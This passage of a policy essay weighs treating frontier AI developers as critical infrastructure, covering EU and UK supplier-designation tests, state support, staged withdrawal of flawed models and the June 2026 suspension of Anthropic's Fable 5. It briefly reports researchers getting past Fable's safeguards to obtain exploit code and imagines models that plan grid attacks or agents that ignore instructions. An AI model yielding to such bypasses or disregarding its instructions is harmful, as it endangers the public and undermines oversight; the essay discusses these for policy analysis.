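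To pass the customer test, OpenAI would need 200 firms, only 13% of its customers, to use its models for critical or important functions. If one in five did, the number would be 304. Large firms tend to adopt AI earlier than small ones, so OpenAI would probably also pass the test based on assets. A single global bank would satisfy the test for systemic banks, though OpenAI would also need a systemic exchange, a clearing house or three other systemic firms.

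The test on substitutes is the hardest to meet. It also requires 200 firms, because the threshold is 10% of the whole category, not of OpenAI's customers. Of the 304 firms using OpenAI's models for critical work, two thirds would have to find switching highly difficult or have no alternative with enough capacity. Many can still move office work to Gemini or Claude without much trouble, and a firm with such easily replaced uses would not count. A bank that had spent a year testing an agent for payment checks might well count, but the regulation doesn't define "highly difficult".

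On these assumptions, OpenAI could pass the customer test today but still fail the substitutes test, which fits the Paris officials' view that AI developers are likely to meet the criteria in future. Anthropic is further from passing. In the survey, 35% of companies used its models, or 700 firms in the example, so 29% of those firms would have to use Claude for critical functions for it to pass the customer test. Whether either company actually passes depends on the registers, which may be incomplete because a bank that doesn't know its fraud software runs on GPT won't record it.

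### The British regime

Britain has a similar scheme, under which the Treasury designates "critical third parties" and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them. The Treasury designated Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle from 13 July 2026 (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). It added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three payments or financial software companies on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Five of these nine companies are also on the EU list, and none of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

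In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee said the Treasury must designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026). The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, later criticised the Treasury's "apparent inertia", Computer Weekly reports. Less than four weeks before the deadline, the Treasury has met the part of the demand that concerns cloud providers.

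British regulators can make binding rules for designated suppliers, whereas the EU's overseers can only recommend improvements. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* mentions six fundamental rules, similar to the general principles for financial firms. Tech Monitor reports that the suppliers must also test their resilience and regularly assess themselves. The oversight covers only the services on which the financial system relies. For an AI developer, it could cover the business interface but not the consumer chat application.

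DORA also makes the designated providers pay for the inspectors, though Huertas and Schmidt expect some to pass the cost on to their customers. The British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their own oversight costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

### A version for every sector

DORA's method could be extended to hospitals, utilities and transport, but some of it would have to change. Each operator would first need a register of the models it uses, what it uses them for, the suppliers it gets them through, and how long it could manage without them. Financial firms already record much of this, but most other operators would have to start from scratch.

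Assets are a poor measure of a hospital's importance, so each sector would need its own measure, such as patients treated or electricity supplied. The law would also have to add up dependence across sectors. Otherwise, a provider that supported critical functions at 8% of hospitals, 8% of grid operators and 8% of water companies would fall below a 10% threshold in every sector, even though its failure would affect all three at once.

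A bank can often delay a new service while it changes supplier, but a last-resort order to stop using a model could endanger patients if a hospital had no replacement ready. Authorities would therefore have to set a transition period for each use and check the substitute before the deadline. They would also need a common overseer, since a provider can't reasonably answer the same questions from a hospital regulator, a grid regulator and a railway office in each of 27 countries.

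Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill comes closest to such a scheme, because it would let regulators in several sectors designate critical suppliers. Like DORA, it selects suppliers because others depend on them. Neither would cover a dangerous model with no customers, so a scheme of this kind can't replace rules based on how dangerous a model is.

In the Carnegie study, Pendleton and colleagues recommend that the practices operators of critical systems learned from earlier technologies be applied to AI now, before operators become dependent on it and reversing course becomes too costly. They address this advice to federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies. They think the current investment boom can cover the cost of making AI more resilient, but that this opportunity won't last long.

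Their point about timing is a persuasive reason for measures that keep switching easy, such as registers, tested fallbacks and longer notice before a model is retired. It is a weaker reason to place full infrastructure duties on providers now, when it is unclear whether even OpenAI would meet DORA's test on substitutes. Governments could start the registers now and designate a provider once the entries show that enough operators can't replace it.

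## State support, and powers to keep a model running or to stop it

A company that the American government counts as critical infrastructure can get government help that other companies have to pay for. Officials also take more interest in whether its service keeps running. They will nearly always want a waterworks to keep running, but they may need a frontier AI model to stop immediately.

### What the American label brings

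Companies in a designated sector can call on federal incident response teams, security software and help keeping their operations running, according to Johnson. They receive tailored threat intelligence in real time and can use Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a federal programme for finding weaknesses in networks. Much of this is free. Each of the 16 sectors has a lead agency, and CISA already fills that role for eight. When departments are short of staff or money, designation influences whom they help first.

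Designation doesn't in itself speed up building permits. Large data centres already get faster permits, because in July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up approvals for those that add more than 100 megawatts of demand.

Germany's draft umbrella act was much less generous. According to the notes to the December 2023 draft, the act doesn't decide how to distribute resources, and an installation gets no preference merely for being critical. The association of municipal utilities (VKU) objected in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557* (2024). It argued that operators who take on duties for society's sake should get special rights in return, and noted that staff of critical facilities could travel during pandemic curfews. It proposed a clause declaring the protection of critical installations to be in the "overriding public interest".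 Officials would then have to give that protection great weight in every decision, for example when historic monument rules stood in the way of a security fence.

Electricity would often be a model provider's scarcest resource. Under the drafters' approach, KRITIS status alone wouldn't entitle a critical data centre in Frankfurt to demand power ahead of a factory. VKU's clause would give it an argument for priority. Priority makes sense for a pumping station, but by the interior ministry's formula, a data centre drawing 104 megawatts uses as much electricity as 500,000 people. Giving it priority in a shortage could harm other people more than losing access to the model would.

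### Whether the label would subsidise a few firms

DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (June 2026) put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $47 billion and its value at almost $1 trillion. Taxpayers may reasonably ask why a company this large should get free security software.

The label could also entrench the companies that have it. They would help the lead agency draft standards, and lenders might assume that the government would never let them fail. Another danger is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the loss. A provider that expects a federal team to clean up after a break-in has less reason to pay for a good team of its own.

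The usual reply is that state attackers are beyond any company's own means. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no company can defend itself alone because the weaknesses extend across companies. The largest providers do lack the state's intelligence on foreign hackers and its legal power to disrupt them, but they do not lack money. The most capable attacker RAND describes spends up to $1 billion on an operation, about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at the June rate.

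The government should therefore share intelligence with all serious developers, including small ones, and charge the rich ones for software and emergency teams. It could also reserve its help for companies that meet a security baseline, which would reduce the moral hazard.

Some companies may not welcome government attention. Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026) predicts that once a company's models count as critical infrastructure, governments will seek influence over how it deploys them. Military officials may regard limits that a company sets for safety as a weakness in their supply. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by naming the company a supply chain risk.

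### A dangerous flaw in a model that hospitals use

Suppose the EU's AI Office discovers that a popular model gives a working plan for attacking power grids to any user who phrases the request a certain way. Forty hospitals use the same model to schedule operations, and six grid operators use it to rank alarms. Switching it off would protect the public from attackers, but it might delay surgery and would take a tool away from grid operators at risk of attack.

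The European Commission would use its power under the EU AI Act to have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a product from reaching new customers and recall as taking it out of service for existing ones. If the Commission applied these definitions to models, it could block new customers while letting the hospitals keep using the model.

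The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission issues such an order, but the Commission can act without waiting if the matter is urgent. The hospitals have no comparable right to be heard, and the Act gives them no notice period.

NIS2 wouldn't prevent the withdrawal, because the provider's duty to restore its service after a failure doesn't oblige it to keep offering a particular model. The provider might have to warn the hospitals about the flaw, but the hospitals must have their own continuity plans.

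Banks are better protected than hospitals because DORA requires their contracts for critical functions to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps serving them after the contract ends. A hospital could negotiate such a clause, but no contract overrides an official order to stop. The laws are therefore compatible with each other. Officials can stop the model, and each hospital then has to manage without it on its own.

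### Stopping a model in stages

How far the two aims conflict depends on whom the flaw endangers.

| Flaw | Who is in danger | Sensible first step | Hospitals and grid operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can trick the model into planning attacks | Outsiders | Close access for unverified users | Keep access, with monitoring |
| The model recommends wrong drug doses | Patients | Block medical questions | Hospitals lose that use first |
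| The model ignores instructions when it acts as an agent | Anyone whose systems it can reach | Switch off all agents | Lose agents, may keep written answers |
| Thieves have copied the weights | Outsiders | Warn authorities and other developers | Keep access |

If thieves have copied a model's weights, switching off the provider's service would harm customers but leave the thieves with their copy. But if an agent is ignoring its instructions, leaving it running in a hospital would be especially dangerous.

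European medicines law already allows a staged withdrawal. When an authority takes a drug off the market, it can in exceptional circumstances let patients who are already taking it continue for a transitional period. Germany also took a staged approach in 2024, when the government agreed with mobile operators that they would remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and replace the two companies' management software elsewhere by the end of 2029. Nobody could allow that much time for a model that helps people attack power grids, but it would still make sense to remove the most dangerous part first.

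Withdrawing a model quickly would do less harm if operators of essential services had a fallback. A law could require providers to keep the previous model available to these operators, and require the operators to test it in advance. The notice period could then match the time they need to switch, unless keeping the newer model running that long would be too dangerous.

This has weaknesses. An older model may have the same flaw. Attackers could steal a hospital's password and use the model through its account. Every customer would also have a reason to claim that its work was essential, so authorities would need to draw up a list in advance, such as a register of which operators rely on the model and for what.

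### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive security work. On the evening of 12 June, the US Commerce Department placed both under export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said it had 90 minutes to comply, whereas Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model.

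The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), a government official gave a broader reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Officials had earlier asked Anthropic to delay the release, but it did not. Yet agencies within the same department had tested Fable and approved it days before the launch.

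If every older model had the same flaw, withdrawing only the newest one achieved little. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its list of tested models is specific enough for others to check. The company has since proposed scoring such bypasses on four points: how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them. A bypass that gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get from existing models would score low on the first point. Such a scale would help officials decide whether to repair, restrict or stop a model, though it would be better if the companies it applies to didn't write it.

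On 26 June, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. The government thus gave infrastructure operators earlier access when it restored Mythos 5, but had not used their status to let them keep the model in the first place.

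Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models, and the department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic doesn't do so. Fable also returned with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before, which makes the product somewhat worse for ordinary customers.

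### What customers lost

Fable had been on sale for three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. No hospital or utility is known to have reduced its services as a result. The episode was therefore a much harder test of how a government stops a model than of how stopping one affects essential services.

Security staff probably lost the most. The German internet industry association, eco, warned in *Anthropic Embargo* (2026) that powerful models help defenders find weaknesses and detect attacks sooner. More than 170 technology executives made a similar argument in an open letter. Nadia Kadhim, quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, feared far-reaching consequences for European hospitals, energy providers and banks. These were forecasts, made when nobody knew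 how long the suspension would last.

If the model had been older, a 19-day suspension would have left a hospital with a five-day buffer and a three-week switching time in difficulty for two weeks. The suspension would have ended two days before the replacement was ready.

### The reaction in Germany

German politicians from three parties treated the suspension as a warning. Marc Henrichmann (CDU), who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, told Handelsblatt that when Germany protects critical infrastructure, it must not let a partner cut off services at will. He said that depending on a tool that others control makes a country "blackmailable", according to osna.fm's *German Security Experts Warn of Strategic Risk*. Konstantin von Notz of the Greens called the American decision extremely short-sighted and expected it to hurt demand for American products.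 Johannes Schätzl (SPD) saw a major strategic risk and wanted a stronger BSI that could analyse advanced models itself.

Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo Institute for economic research, said Europe has under 5% of the world's AI infrastructure and the United States has 75%, and called for more data centres, chip factories and energy supply. Anselm Küsters of the Centrum für Europäische Politik, a think tank in Freiburg, questioned the reason for the order. He argued in stol.it's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* that every AI model has such bypasses in principle, and that using them to justify a worldwide shutdown is a problem.

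Henrichmann's warning is a sound basis for planning, even though the damage in June was small. The politicians' remedies differ in what they can achieve. A stronger BSI could have told German operators within days whether Fable's flaw was serious, but it couldn't have given them access to the model.

### What an EU designation could have changed

European infrastructure law can keep a service running when the installation is in Europe. In September 2022, the German government placed the German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft under the trusteeship of the Bundesnetzagentur to keep their refineries producing fuel. That worked because the refineries, staff and pipelines were within reach of German officials.

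A model whose weights and engineers are in California is beyond the reach of European governments. If the EU had designated Anthropic as critical and ordered it to keep Fable available, the company would still have obeyed the US government, because it faced penalties for disobeying. Storing a copy of the weights in Europe wouldn't have helped, because the Commerce Department's licence requirement covered re-exports and transfers within a country as well as exports, as its later letter in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) shows. An EU law forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, but it covers only those listed in its annex, which are American measures against Cuba and Iran. Extending it to the licence requirement would force an Irish subsidiary to break either European or American law, and the decision would still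 be made in the US.

Designation could have helped European authorities prepare. They would have known which hospitals and grid operators used which model, and could have required a tested substitute. They could also have given the US government a list of essential users, which might have been a starting point for talks because the US made its own infrastructure operators the first exception. The list would not have guaranteed an exemption, since the US rejected a British request for one.

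Only an agreement between governments could limit the American power. The G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use restricted models for cyber defence, according to a Reuters report quoted in *G7 „Trusted Partners“ für KI* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls for a permanent transatlantic forum because it expects similar disputes over later models. If the events of June were repeated, either would be more useful to a German hospital than a critical infrastructure certificate for Anthropic.

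### Who should be able to stop a model

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. Just Security points out that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from an existing or new statute.

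The export controls made the government's nominally voluntary requests harder to refuse. Two weeks after they took effect, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. It received approval for a general release in July. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the result an involuntary licensing regime. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

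Much of the criticism concerns how the government uses this power. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals "opaque" and "almost vibes-based" because officials had not hired the experts they needed. The James Madison Institute worries that an official who can block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including over a model's output. The Center for American Progress adds that under secret rules a president could give one political party early access to a model and refuse it to the other. Nobody has shown that this happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the framework is unpublished.

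Others object to restricting releases at all. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) predicts that the restrictions will slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. The June suspension gives this prediction some support, because French President Emmanuel Macron said his country wouldn't buy models that someone could switch off overnight.

Few of the critics want the government to have no power to stop a model. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with published reasons, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the suspension, similarly supported a power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, and said the order met none of those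 conditions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

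Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". This is when a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees, for instance through rules that only the largest can afford to follow. Sacks had objected to licensing on the same grounds in June and had kept it out of the executive order. The worry has some basis, because evaluators and tests cost a small developer a larger share of its income than they cost Google, and officials would probably consult the leading companies when writing the tests.

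The waiting period is less open to the charge of protecting incumbents. It would mainly slow companies that already have a much stronger model, and because the best open-weight developers are only some months behind them, a three-month wait would erase a good part of their lead. Whether the rest of the plan protects incumbents depends on where Congress sets the thresholds and who designs the tests. An authority could reduce that risk by paying for small developers' tests and keeping company staff out of the final decision.

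Hospitals and grid operators are much better off if officials stop a model before release, when no service relies on it yet. But testing won't find everything, as Fable's withdrawal a few days after its approval shows, so governments also need a power to act after release. Such an order should specify which essential users keep access, for how long, and which older model they can fall back on. A court should be able to review the order within days.
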